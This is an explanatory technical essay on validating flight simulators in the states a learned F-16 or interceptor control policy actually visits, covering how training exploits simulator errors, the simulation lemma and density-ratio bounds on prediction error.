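# Validating simulators in the states a learned control policy actually visits

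## The simulator, the policy and the states it visits

A simulator is a computer program that calculates, step by step, how a physical system will behave. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and robots use simulators to train and test control software, because a simulated crash harms nobody and a computer can run far more trials than a test range can. The results are useful only if the simulator resembles the real system. Validation means comparing the simulator's output with real measurements to find out how closely it matches that system.

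This work becomes harder when the software under test is a learned policy. A policy is the function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. An algorithm produces a learned policy by trying actions in the simulator and adjusting the function until it scores well. Each action changes the state of the simulated system, so the policy determines which states the simulation visits. These can include states in which nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

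Since 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run a program on AI pilots for dogfights, meaning combat between aircraft within sight of each other. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 four teams loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard, and flew them against simulated adversaries. The program manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he called expected. The announcement omits the flight conditions in which the differences arose, which matter most for judging the simulator. Dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 followed in 2023 and 2024 (DARPA, *ACE*). DARPA (2026) announced that by July 2026 an agent was flying a converted standard F-16, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take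 back control by flipping a switch.

### A pursuit in simulation

Suppose a learned policy flies a combat aircraft, and its only task is to get behind an opponent at close range and keep the aircraft's nose on the target. This setup follows the simulated F-16 duel in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), where the trained agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in all five matches.

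The state is the set of variables that, together with the action, determine what happens next. In the pursuit, it includes the aircraft's position, velocity, attitude (which way it points and tilts), rates of rotation, thrust and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), as well as the opponent's position, velocity and attitude. The action consists of aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. The first three go to the aircraft's flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces. The test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the F-16 needs this computer because its designers relaxed its natural stability to make it more agile. Without constant correction, it does not return to steady flight after a disturbance. A simulator of the aircraft therefore has to reproduce the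 flight control software as well as the airflow.

A simulator step takes the current state and action and computes the next state. In the F-16 model that Search uses, thirteen equations do this. Twelve of them describe forces, moments, kinematics and position along three axes, and the last describes the delay with which thrust follows the throttle. With s for the state, a for the action and s′ for the next state:

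simulator: s′ = f_sim(s, a)

aircraft: s′ = f_real(s, a)

Because of gusts and other chance influences, s′ is really a range of possible next states, but this complicates the notation more than the argument. Nobody can write down f_real, so test teams can only measure it, one flight at a time. The one-step error is the difference between the simulator's output and that of f_real, given the same state and action. It can be negligible in one state and large in another.

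The learned pilot issues a new action fifty times per simulated second. A run ends when one aircraft's "health" reaches zero or after 300 seconds, so it contains up to 15,000 steps. An aircraft loses health while it is inside its opponent's gun zone, a cone two degrees wide that reaches from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose. The rate of loss falls linearly from 1 per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft that descends below 1,000 feet loses outright.

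An untrained policy would hardly ever earn a reward for damage, so Pope and colleagues added graded rewards for pointing the nose at the opponent, sitting behind its tail and closing in, along with penalties for flying too low or overshooting. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over many runs. That total does not measure how accurate the simulator is.

### The loop

An engineer who checks a model of a landing-gear strut draws up a table of loads and compares the model with the strut at each one. In the pursuit, the test team sets only the starting condition and the opponent. The policy issues an action, the simulator computes the resulting state, and the policy issues another action in response. From the second step onward, each input to the simulator depends on the simulator's earlier output and the policy's response to it. The team therefore cannot list the inputs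 before running the policy, and a different policy would produce different inputs from the same starting condition.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the controller and the process that generates the data "inextricably intertwined". They were writing about fitting models to recorded data, but the remark applies equally to testing an existing model.

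Pope and colleagues discovered by accident how much this loop can amplify small differences. They ran identical networks on identical inputs on two kinds of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about a millionth, probably because the processors round numbers differently. This discrepancy fed back fifty times a second and pushed the simulated aircraft off its earlier path, sometimes far enough to turn a win into a loss. A tester who compared the two processors one input at a time would have seen near-perfect agreement and passed both. The team responded by training with state values cut to six decimal places and action values cut to two.

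Two runs can diverge early and still visit the same kinds of states about equally often, so the rounding did not necessarily lead the policy into new kinds of states. The episode shows that a single run is too sensitive to be strong evidence in a validation argument, and that the policy's behavior over many runs is more useful.

### Visited states as a distribution

Let the policy fly many runs from a fixed mix of starting conditions, pool all the steps, and record what fraction of them falls in each region of states and actions. The result is a probability distribution. "Visited states" means exactly this: the states and actions a policy passes through, weighted by how often. For a policy π,

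d_π(s, a) = (expected number of steps at s, a) ÷ (expected number of steps in a run)

where "at s, a" means in a small region around them, since continuous variables almost never take the same values twice. Ross and Bagnell use a close relative of this definition, in which a discount factor gives later steps less weight.

If each state-action pair has a score, the expected total score of a run is its expected length multiplied by the average score under the distribution d_π. A state that the policy never enters contributes nothing, however badly the simulator represents it. A rare state may still contribute a lot if the score there is extreme, as in a collision.

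The states a policy visits depend on its opponent and starting conditions as well as on the policy itself. Pope and colleagues' agent switched between three specialized sub-policies, and the share of time it spent in each differed sharply depending on whether it faced an opponent that moved at random or a copy of itself. To train two of the sub-policies for shooting, the team started runs with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone, so that such states would make up more of the training data. A validation team that has recorded the states a policy visits against one opponent should not assume that it will visit the same states against another.

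The states a policy visits also depend on the physics, so every policy has two distributions of visited states, one in the simulator and one in reality. Suppose the pursuit policy starts from the same state in both and favors a hard turn at a high angle of attack, where the simulator understates the drag. The simulated aircraft loses 10 knots per second in the turn and the real one loses 15. At fifty steps a second, the one-step error in speed is a tenth of a knot, but after six seconds the real aircraft is 30 knots slower than the simulated one. The policy reacts to speed, so in the real aircraft it now lowers the nose to regain speed. The opponent then escapes the gun zone, and the real aircraft enters low, slow states that the simulated one seldom reaches.

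Before any flight, engineers can measure the distribution of states the policy visits in simulation, in as much detail as computing time allows. They can measure the real distribution only by flying, a few runs at a time, and some of the states of greatest interest may be dangerous. The simulated distribution can stand in for the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate, which is what validation is supposed to establish.

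If the simulator were exactly right at every state and action the policy visits in simulation, the real aircraft would visit the same distribution of states, because from the same start the two would match at every step. So a test team doesn't need to show that the simulator is right in states the policy never reaches. Real simulators are only approximately right, so how well this reasoning holds depends largely on how quickly the simulated and real distributions diverge.

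### Valid for a use, in a region

The US Department of Defense defines verification, validation and accreditation of simulators in Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024). Verification determines whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

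Whether a simulator is valid depends on its intended use. A simulator that reproduces an aircraft perfectly but leaves out wakes, the disturbed air that trails behind other aircraft, would be excellent for estimating fuel consumption on a solo transit flight. But it would be wrong directly behind the opponent's tail, which is where the reward sends the pursuit policy.

Sargent (2015) points out in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Failure under one condition makes the model invalid for its intended domain, but success under many conditions does not guarantee that it is valid throughout that domain.

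NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the "domain of validation" as the region enclosing the sets of inputs for which a model's responses compare favorably with the referent, meaning the data or knowledge against which engineers check it. NASA distinguishes this domain from the model's limits, the wider bounds within which the program still produces results. Outside the domain but within the limits, a simulator still returns speeds and positions to the usual number of decimal places, and its output may not show that it has left the validated region. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) likewise ties accreditation for operational testing to the intended region of the operational envelope.

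A test team cannot practically validate the simulator everywhere. With thirteen variables for each of two aircraft and four commands for the learned pilot, the pursuit has thirty dimensions. Ten levels of each give 10^30 combinations, while a million full-length runs contain only 15 billion steps. Many combinations are physically impossible, and one good measurement can often represent nearby combinations, but too many would still remain to test.

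### The envelope and the optimizer

Engineers managed for decades without answering the question in this form, because they designed their controllers for a specified envelope. A hand-written controller also works in a feedback loop, so the states it visits also depend on what it does. But its designer first fixes the ranges of speed, altitude, angle of attack and load that it must handle, then writes the control law for those ranges and adds limits to keep the aircraft inside them. The simulator has to be accurate within this envelope, and the test team can choose test conditions from the same specification.

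*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety limiter that flew on the X-62A in September 2024. The limiter uses control barrier functions, which are functions of the state that stay non-negative as long as the aircraft is within its limits. It alters any command that would make one of these functions negative. The 14 test points combined constraints the designers had stated in advance, and included pilots deliberately flying against the limits. The limiter succeeded on all of them. Fourteen points cannot prove a limiter sound in every condition, but it made sense to test at the limits because that is where the limiter has to act.

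This approach has been hard to apply to close pursuit. Search cites an F-16 system called Death Claw as an example of classical control, in which a fixed formula computes commands from the error between the desired and the actual state. Death Claw flew automatic gun runs against ground targets with some success, but it was not a viable option against other aircraft. Optimization can produce a policy where hand-written rules fall short. However, the part of the flight envelope the aircraft will fight in is determined only during optimization, and it can change whenever engineers retrain. There are also reasons to expect optimization to favor states in which the simulator errs to the policy's advantage.

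Engineers can add a limiter that, if it works, keeps a learned pilot's speed, altitude and angle of attack within known bounds. But these bounds do not determine the geometry between two aircraft or how much time the policy spends at the edge of the flight envelope. A simulator validated mostly in the middle of the envelope could serve well if the policy spends one percent of its time at the edge, and badly if it spends sixty percent there.

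So nobody can collect enough evidence to show that the simulator is right everywhere, and "inside the envelope" is too coarse a requirement. In which states must the simulator be right, and how can we know that it is?

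## How training leads a policy to states where the simulator is wrong

Training raises predicted reward, and predicted reward has two parts:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + G(π)

J_sim is the average total reward of policy π over simulated runs, and J_real is the average it would earn over real ones. The simulator's errors cause the difference between them, G = J_sim − J_real. The training algorithm receives only J_sim, which it can raise by making the policy fly better or by moving the policy into states that make G larger, and it cannot distinguish between the two.

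### How an error becomes reward

In the pursuit example, the simulator understates drag at high angles of attack. Early in training, the policy tries small variations on its actions, and some take the aircraft to those angles. There the simulated aircraft keeps more speed than a real one would, so it stays behind the opponent longer and does more damage. The algorithm therefore makes those actions more likely. In the next batch of runs, the policy visits the same states more often, tries variations around them, and finds some that benefit even more from the missing drag.

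Pope and colleagues used two standard techniques that would lead a policy to simulator errors sooner. Their algorithm gives a bonus for varied actions, so the policy explores widely, and it trains on stored past steps, favoring the most significant ones. These techniques help a policy find errors just as well as they help it find good tactics.

Suppose that the simulator overstates drag in some other maneuver. The policy tries the maneuver, loses speed and stops using it. It then almost never visits the states in that region, so even test flights of the finished policy will not expose the error, and the team loses a good maneuver without noticing. Errors that make predicted reward higher than real reward are therefore overrepresented among the errors that remain in the states the policy visits.

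This bias arises even if the simulator is not optimistic on average. Suppose several maneuvers are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training picks the maneuver with the highest score. With two maneuvers, the expected error of the winner is 0.56σ in its favor. With ten it is 1.5σ, and with a hundred it is 2.5σ. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the winner less accurate. Real differences between maneuvers reduce the bias. If one of two maneuvers is truly better by 3σ, the expected error of the winner drops to about 0.06σ, because the errors rarely change which maneuver wins.

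Engineers saw this problem long before today's learning algorithms. In the 1990s Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design programs for a system that brakes landing aircraft with a cable. Some programs got near-perfect scores by producing forces so large that they overflowed and the simulator recorded them as zero. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated swimming and walking creatures, warned in 1994 that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error.

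### Drift without a flattering error

A policy can also leave the validated region because the task requires it. Close pursuit requires hard turns however the simulator computes drag, and the validation team may have flown only gentle ones. The simulator may then overestimate or underestimate reward, and errors in different states may partly cancel. When a policy exploits simulator errors, predicted reward exceeds real reward, and the gap tends to widen as training continues. A team that finds its policy outside the validation data cannot tell which problem it has just from the states the policy visits.

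The real aircraft can also drift into states that no simulated run contained. The policy was not trained in those states, so it may act badly there even if the simulator would have been accurate.

### Maneuvers beyond the tables

According to the textbook *Aircraft System Identification*, public F-16 simulations get their aerodynamics from wind-tunnel tests of a 16-percent-scale model and their thrust from engine tests on the ground. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents one such simulation as a test problem. The program can look up aerodynamic coefficients in tables, interpolating between entries, or compute them from a polynomial fitted to the tables. Even within the range the tables cover, the values are approximate and vary with what the aircraft carries, so some of the paper's test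 cases change the coefficients by 40 percent or more.

A simulator can't interpolate beyond the last entry in a table, so the programmer can hold the last value constant (clamping), continue the last slope (extrapolation) or stop the run. If the table ends at 45 degrees, clamping gives an aircraft at 60 degrees the coefficients it had at 45. Extrapolation continues a trend that the real airflow may no longer follow. A polynomial returns a value at any angle, but outside the fitted range its highest powers dominate and the value can become absurd. If such values increase a policy's reward, training will keep leading the policy back to the states that produce them.

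One open-source version of the textbook F-16 model lists limits of −20 to 45 degrees for angle of attack, 300 to 900 feet per second for airspeed and 5,000 to 40,000 feet for altitude. A dogfight with a floor of 1,000 feet, like the one Pope and colleagues simulated with a different F-16 model, could go below this model's minimum altitude. Such limits depend on each model's data. The F-18 research model in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), for example, has aerodynamic data for angles of attack from −15 to 90 degrees.

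*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learned controller for the F-16. Its simulator stops computing the motion when the angle of attack or the sideslip (the sideways angle of the airflow) leaves the range of the aerodynamic tables, "to prevent the model from misbehaving". The policy therefore can't gain reward from aerodynamic values that the tables don't support. But stopping must carry a penalty. Otherwise, if an aircraft that is doing badly keeps collecting penalties, the policy could learn to leave the tables on purpose to end the run.

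It is also easy to lose control of the real aircraft at the edge. *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, a 1979 NASA report, describes pilots flying low-speed combat maneuvers in a simulation based on F-16 wind-tunnel tests. The simulated aircraft was prone to departures in pitch, a form of loss of control, during rapid, large movements. Rewarding a policy for quickly pointing the aircraft's nose at a target encourages such movements, and a small error in the pitching moment could decide whether the simulated aircraft recovers.

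A simulator that omits limits and delays in the controls can also make a policy look better than it is. Heidlauf and colleagues name sensor and actuator models as possible additions to their simulation. Without an actuator model, a control surface reaches the commanded angle immediately, and a policy can reverse it from one step to the next without penalty.

In *FALCON-S*, El Hariry, Lima and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy can come to depend on a fast response. Their simulator includes servo lag and stops on the control surfaces, but the default training has no extra delay and no turbulence. They trained policies to follow commanded bank angles, then tested them with added delay and turbulence. On one simulated aircraft, an 80-millisecond delay in the observations raised the root-mean-square bank error from 2.0 to 20.6 degrees, and a 100-millisecond delay in the commands raised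 it to 21.7. On a smaller aircraft, the same delays raised the error from 1.3 degrees to 9.7 and 11.7, respectively. That aircraft also exceeded its flight limits in all four maneuvers under the strongest turbulence, though the test used only one gust pattern. Results from a simulator without these delays would have greatly overstated how well both policies control any aircraft that has them.

### Geometry and the choice of opponent

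No table marks the limits of the relative positions between aircraft that a simulator models correctly. A simulator can compute each aircraft's motion perfectly and still get their interaction wrong. Pope and colleagues mention no collisions in the rules they describe. Two of their three sub-policies got the same reward for a shot from any direction, so they learned to attack head-on as well, and the agent used aggressive head-on shots against the human pilot. A real head-on pass risks a collision, so a simulator that omits this risk makes the tactic look better than it is.

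Weapons can produce the same effect at longer range. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a training environment for missile combat beyond visual range. In one check, Sun and Tan launched a simulated missile at an F-16 about 16 nautical miles away. Changing only the missile's guidance law cut the time to impact from 36 to 28 seconds and raised the speed at impact from Mach 1.35 to 1.71. They call this a qualitative sanity check, not a validation of the weapon. A policy that decides when to fire will settle on distances and angles from which the simulated missile arrives in time, so a modeling choice like this can shift the distances and angles of the whole engagement.

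The opponent is also part of the simulator. Sun and Tan supply scripted opponents, including ones that fly straight, move at random, attack or keep their distance. If a scripted opponent always evades in the same way, a policy can learn to wait where it will arrive. Even if the aerodynamics are accurate, the simulator will then overestimate the policy's reward against an opponent that adapts.

Pope and colleagues trained their agent through self-play, in which it fights copies of itself, and against thirty other opponents. They began with easy scripted opponents. Once the agent won more than half its matches, they added earlier versions of the agent, its individual sub-policies and imitations of rival teams' agents. After that, the agent faced an opponent more often if its recent results against that opponent were poor. Each opponent's share could range from 0.2 to 11.7 percent. When this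 mix changes, the states the policy visits in training change too.

Self-play warrants particular caution because both aircraft fly under the same faulty physics. If the simulator understates drag in hard turns, the copy of the policy that turns harder wins, and the other must turn as hard or lose. Competition then pushes both toward states where the simulator is wrong. Their win rates against each other stay near one half, so this can't be detected from the scores. It is unknown whether this happened in the AlphaDogfight Trials, because every match took place in simulation.

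### Sensor conditions

Search points out that the agent on the X-62A receives its opponent's state directly from the opponent. An aircraft in combat would have to work out the opponent's state from sensors. Infrared trackers can lose a target that has little contrast with the sky, radar warning receivers can signal threats that are not there, and an enemy can deny the aircraft GPS.

Pope and colleagues' simulator likewise supplied the opponent's position, velocity and attitude without sensor noise. A policy given this information does not need to keep the opponent in view. It can fly a maneuver that puts the opponent behind its own tail, where a real sensor might return nothing, and still receive the opponent's exact state. The simulator can therefore overstate how well the policy would perform in a real aircraft, even if every aerodynamic force is right.

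Adding random noise may not be enough to correct it. In El Hariry and colleagues' tests, the highest level of sensor noise raised the bank error from 1.3 to 1.4 degrees on one aircraft and left it unchanged on the other. A policy can average out small random errors over many steps, but not a vanished target or a persistent false one.

### A learned interceptor in flight

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, took a learned policy through training and into the air. Their interceptor is a model aircraft weighing 2.9 kilograms, with a wingspan of 1.7 meters and a camera in its nose. Detection software draws a box around the target in the image, and a filter turns the boxes into estimates of the target's position and speed. The policy uses these to command the throttle and control surfaces directly. Data from three flights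 went into the aerodynamic model. Training varied the aircraft's parameters by up to 30 percent and included camera delays and periods without detections.

In the first flight tests, the team struggled to keep a moving aircraft in the camera's view while switching on the policy, and could not tell whether the controller or the vision system had caused a failed attempt. It therefore switched to virtual targets, using a program to compute where they would appear in the image. This let the team test flight control without having to detect a small aircraft.

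| Target | Engagements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 interceptions |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 interceptions, 2 near misses, 2 aborted |
| Real aircraft, evading | 6 | 3 counted as interceptions |

In the last group, the pilots took over to avoid a collision. The three distances, estimated from video stills, were at most about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 meters, while an interception in simulation required coming within 3 meters. The aircraft came closer than the stills show, but nobody knows by how much because the target's flight log was corrupted. The team trained more than 120 policies but discusses only the one that succeeded in flight, so it is unclear how often such policies transfer.

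Simulated runs ended at interception, so the policy never trained on the moments after a hit. The real aircraft kept flying, and in three of the six engagements with a stationary target it turned aggressively to get the target back in view. In earlier flights the policy had received telemetry 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained at 40 to 50. An earlier design also used the time since the start of the engagement as an input. On the real aircraft the controller ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority on and off, so this input grew far beyond its training values and the policy became unpredictable. The team matched the telemetry rate and removed the time input. All three mismatches are cases of drift, because the policy gained nothing from them in training, and comparing aerodynamic forces would not have revealed them.

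In one successful engagement, the camera lost the target for at least 1.7 seconds and the policy carried on, as it had learned to do. But training had included no false detections, and in the first engagement with a real target, the interceptor chased something else, perhaps a bird.

The policy could also exploit the simulator's lift formula, which is linear in the angle of attack and contains no stall. With the elevator centered, the lift coefficient is 1.6 at 25 degrees, close to the highest angle in the identification flights, and 3.3 at 60 degrees, the limit eventually used for ending a run. A real wing loses lift once it stalls. High lift also slows the simulated aircraft, because drag grows with the square of lift, but a policy might still use it to turn very tightly. The team first tried ending runs at 25 degrees, which cut many of them short before the policy had learned to avoid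 a stall. It then added a penalty that starts at 10 degrees. In the simulated engagement that van Hamersveld and colleagues plot, the policy keeps the angle of attack below 10 degrees throughout.

Another error, a mix-up between two frames of reference in the training program, made turning about twice as hard for the policy as it should have been. The team discovered this only after the flights. Errors that lower scores are easy to miss because the low scores can be blamed on a difficult task. This one may even have helped, since the real aircraft turned more readily than the simulated one.

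The policy swings the rudder back and forth, in simulation and in flight, and the aircraft yaws visibly. The team has not explained this habit, but they ruled out several causes and suspect that it raises some part of the reward. The rudder acts through the yawing moment and the side force, which are among the worst-fitting parts of the aerodynamic model. The fit statistic, for which 1 would be perfect, never exceeded 0.43 for yaw and 0.12 for side force, compared with 0.80 for lift. The estimated effect of the rudder on side force even changed sign from one flight to another. The policy is therefore constantly exciting the part of the simulator with the weakest support, although this does not prove that it exploits the errors there. Retraining with better yaw data would show whether the habit depends on those errors.

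### When exploitation is mild

A policy will exploit a simulator error only if it can reach the states where the error occurs and earn more reward there than from behaviour that doesn't depend on the error. The interceptor's angle-of-attack penalty kept its policy from reaching one such error. Restricting the policy's actions can have a similar effect. In Sun and Tan's environment, the policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed every 0.4 seconds, and a conventional controller moves the control surfaces. The policy therefore cannot search for unusual rudder movements that the aerodynamic model gets wrong, although it can still choose distances at which errors in the missile model favour it.

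Varying the simulator's parameters during training helps against errors that appear in only some versions of the simulator, because a tactic that depends on those errors fails in the other versions. It doesn't help when every version leaves out the same effect. For example, if Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied the slope of their lift line by 30 percent in either direction, the simulated wing would still never stall.

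The X-62A and the interceptor both succeeded in flight, which is some evidence that their policies exploited simulator errors only to a limited extent. But a policy can have a high overall success rate even if the simulator overstates its performance in a few maneuvers or against a few opponents. Engineers can look for such errors directly by training policies to find them.

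## How simulator error becomes error in predicted performance

A large simulator error can leave predicted performance almost unchanged, and a tiny one can change the outcome of a fight. The simulation lemma gives the exact relation between one-step errors and the gap G(π) = J_sim − J_real. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) present it as a comparison of a single policy's value under two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on how a learning agent should explore. The lemma also applies to a hand-built flight simulator, because the proof does not depend on where the model came from.

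### Swapping one step at a time

Let V_sim(s) be the average reward the policy collects from state s to the end of the run when the simulator computes every remaining step, and let V_real(s) be the same quantity for the real aircraft. The state includes the time left in the run. We assume for now that the simulator assigns the correct reward to every state and action, so only its predictions of the next state can be wrong.

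Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove the lemma by imagining hybrid runs. The real aircraft flies the first j steps, then the simulator takes over from wherever the aircraft has got to and computes the rest. Let W_j be the average total reward of such a run. W_0 is pure simulation, so it equals J_sim. If a run has N steps, W_N is pure flight and equals J_real. Therefore

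J_sim − J_real = (W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_{N−1} − W_N)

because all the terms in between cancel.

Now compare W_j with W_{j+1}. In both, the real aircraft flies the first j steps and reaches some state s, where the policy chooses an action a. In W_j the simulator computes the next state, s′_sim. In W_{j+1} the aircraft flies one more step and reaches s′_real. From there the simulator computes everything in both cases, so the only difference is the state it continues from:

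W_j − W_{j+1} = average of [V_sim(s′_sim) − V_sim(s′_real)]

Adding up all the steps gives the lemma:

G(π) = N × average over real visited states of [V_sim(s′_sim) − V_sim(s′_real)]

If runs can end early, N is their average length. The one-step error determines how far apart the two next states are, and V_sim determines how much that difference affects later reward. Averaging over the visited states weights each error by how often the policy encounters it.

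In the pursuit example, the simulated aircraft keeps a tenth of a knot too much speed at every step of a hard turn. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so that the average total reward is the probability of winning, and suppose an extra knot raises that probability by half a percentage point. Each step then adds 0.05 percentage points to the gap, and six seconds of turning (300 steps) adds 15 points. Once the fight is effectively over, an extra knot no longer changes the probability of winning, so the same drag error adds nothing to the gap.

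The simulator may also get the reward wrong, for instance by miscalculating the damage from a gun. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) extends the lemma to this case by adding the difference between simulated and real reward at each visited state. A reward error counts once, at the step where it occurs, while an error in the motion can affect all the reward that comes after it.

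### What a tester is missing

The lemma holds for any two models, so they can trade places. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses hybrid runs in which the simulator computes the first j steps and reality takes over. The result is

G(π) = N × average over simulated visited states of [V_real(s′_sim) − V_real(s′_real)]

where N is now the average length of a simulated run. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) states this version for a medical problem, taking patients off devices that support the heart. Both versions are exact and give the same number. Both also need the real next state for the visited states and actions, but they differ in what else they require.

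A tester who uses the states visited in real flight can easily compute V_sim by starting the simulator from any state and running the policy to the end many times. But finding out which states the policy visits requires flying it, and enough flights to do that would also measure J_real directly. The calculation therefore doesn't save any flights, but it is still worth doing afterwards because it divides the gap among the steps, which helps identify the maneuvers responsible.

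Flight data from an earlier policy can help if the new policy behaves almost identically. Luo and colleagues bound the gap using data from such a reference policy, but their bound has an extra term that grows with the difference between the two policies' actions and with the square of the effective length of a run. A modest amount of retraining can therefore make old flight data nearly useless for the guarantee.

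The states visited in simulation are available before any flight, but V_real is not. To measure V_real at a single state, a team would have to put the aircraft into that state repeatedly and let the policy fly to the end each time. *MOPO* (2020), a method for training policies from recorded data, relies on this version of the lemma, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the value function the lemma requires is "not given in practice". MOPO instead uses an estimate of the model's error based on the uncertainty of several learned models.

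Another way around the problem is to replace V_real with the widest range it could have, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). If the score is the probability of winning, no two states can differ in value by more than 1. Call a step wrong when the simulator's next state does not match the real one. Then

|G(π)| ≤ N × (chance of a wrong step, averaged over simulated visited states)

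The right-hand side is the expected number of wrong steps in a run. A team can estimate this number without knowing V_real, as long as it can measure what the aircraft does in a sample of those states.

Speeds and angles never match exactly, so the team has to choose a tolerance, which can hide small errors that accumulate. With a tolerance of half a knot, none of the steps in the hard turn would count as wrong, although their errors add up to 30 knots. Luo and colleagues also give a bound that, instead of counting errors, multiplies the size of each one by the most that the value can change per unit of error. They call the assumption behind this bound strong. Near a collision the bound is hardly usable, because a difference of a meter can separate a win from the loss of both aircraft.

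Combining the simulated visited states with V_sim gives a reasonable approximation when the simulator is nearly right, but the result is no longer exact. A simulator that understates drag may also understate the value of a knot of speed, because speed is so easy to keep in the simulation. The approximation would then give too little weight to the drag error, which is the error the team is looking for.

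### When the validation data come from elsewhere

Both versions of the lemma average the error over states the policy visits. A test team usually has an average over its validation data instead, and those may come from quite different flying. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can matter. In their setting, engineers sample states and actions from a fixed distribution ν, fit a model to what the real system does there, and train a policy in the model. They count cost instead of reward, so lower is better:

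C(π̂) ≤ C(π′) + ε_opt + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) × H × ε_ν

- C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in the real system. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives each step slightly less weight than the one before, so 1 ÷ (1 − γ) acts as the effective length of a run.
- π̂ is the trained policy, and π′ is any policy one cares to compare it with.
- ε_opt is how much better π′ does than π̂ inside the model. It is at most zero if training found the best policy for the model.
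- ε_ν is the one-step error on the data. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every next state, then average over ν. For a deterministic model that is simply right or wrong, this is twice the rate of wrong steps.
- H = γ × R ÷ (1 − γ)², where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of a step. The effective length enters twice because a longer run has more steps that can go wrong and more later cost for each of them to affect.
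- c_π is the largest density ratio, the maximum of d_π(s, a) ÷ ν(s, a) over all states and actions, with d_π taken in the real system. A density ratio is how many times more often the policy visits a state and action than the data do.

The bound follows from the lemma. The real difference in cost between π̂ and π′ is the sum of the model's error in predicting the cost of π̂, the difference between the two policies' predicted costs, and the model's error in predicting the cost of π′. The lemma bounds both model errors by an average over visited states. Since d_π is at most c_π times ν everywhere, that average is at most c_π times the average over the data.

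This argument also applies to a finished simulator that a team checks against validation data from ν, even if engineers did not fit it to data from ν. If the team only wants to know how far off the prediction for one policy can be, it needs just one of the model errors, which is at most ½ × c_π × H × ε_ν.

The ratio has no upper limit. If the policy visits a state that the validation flights never entered, the denominator is zero, and the validation error puts no limit on the simulator's error there. One such region makes c_π infinite, because c_π is the maximum of the ratio. Ross and Bagnell note that a policy trained on data from an existing controller can therefore be arbitrarily worse than that controller. Dann and colleagues use a similar constant in their guarantees and call a guarantee "void" when the data do not cover the states a policy will visit.

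Spreading the validation data evenly over all states and actions would make the density ratio finite, but still too large to be of much use. If a policy divided its time equally among a billion of the pursuit's 10^30 state-action combinations, the ratio would be 10^21 in each.

Ross and Bagnell report that a better proof could not remove the ratio, because their bound holds with equality in some cases. A simple case uses the probability of winning. The same reasoning shows that the simulated and real probabilities differ by at most c_π × N × (rate of wrong steps in the validation data). Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and the policy makes one hard pull in each run. In a tenth of these pulls the real aircraft stalls and loses the fight, but the simulated one never stalls. The simulator is right everywhere else, and the policy wins whenever the aircraft does not stall, so the simulator overstates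 the probability of winning by 10 percentage points.

The pull makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's steps. Suppose it makes up only one in 20,000 validation steps, which gives a density ratio of 20, and that no other ratio is higher. The simulator is then wrong in one validation step out of 200,000, and the bound is 20 × 1,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1, which equals the 10 points.

### Two regions

Most cases are less extreme. Suppose the flight envelope consists of region A, with moderate angles of attack, and region B, with high ones, and that the simulator is much less reliable in B.

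| Region | Share of validation data | Share of the policy's steps | Density ratio | Chance of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (moderate) | 98% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.1% |
| B (high) | 2% | 40% | 20 | 5% |

The same simulator has an average error rate of about 0.2% on the validation data (0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%) and about 2.1% in the states the policy visits (0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5%). At fifty steps a second, the team expects a wrong step about every ten seconds, but the policy encounters one about every second.

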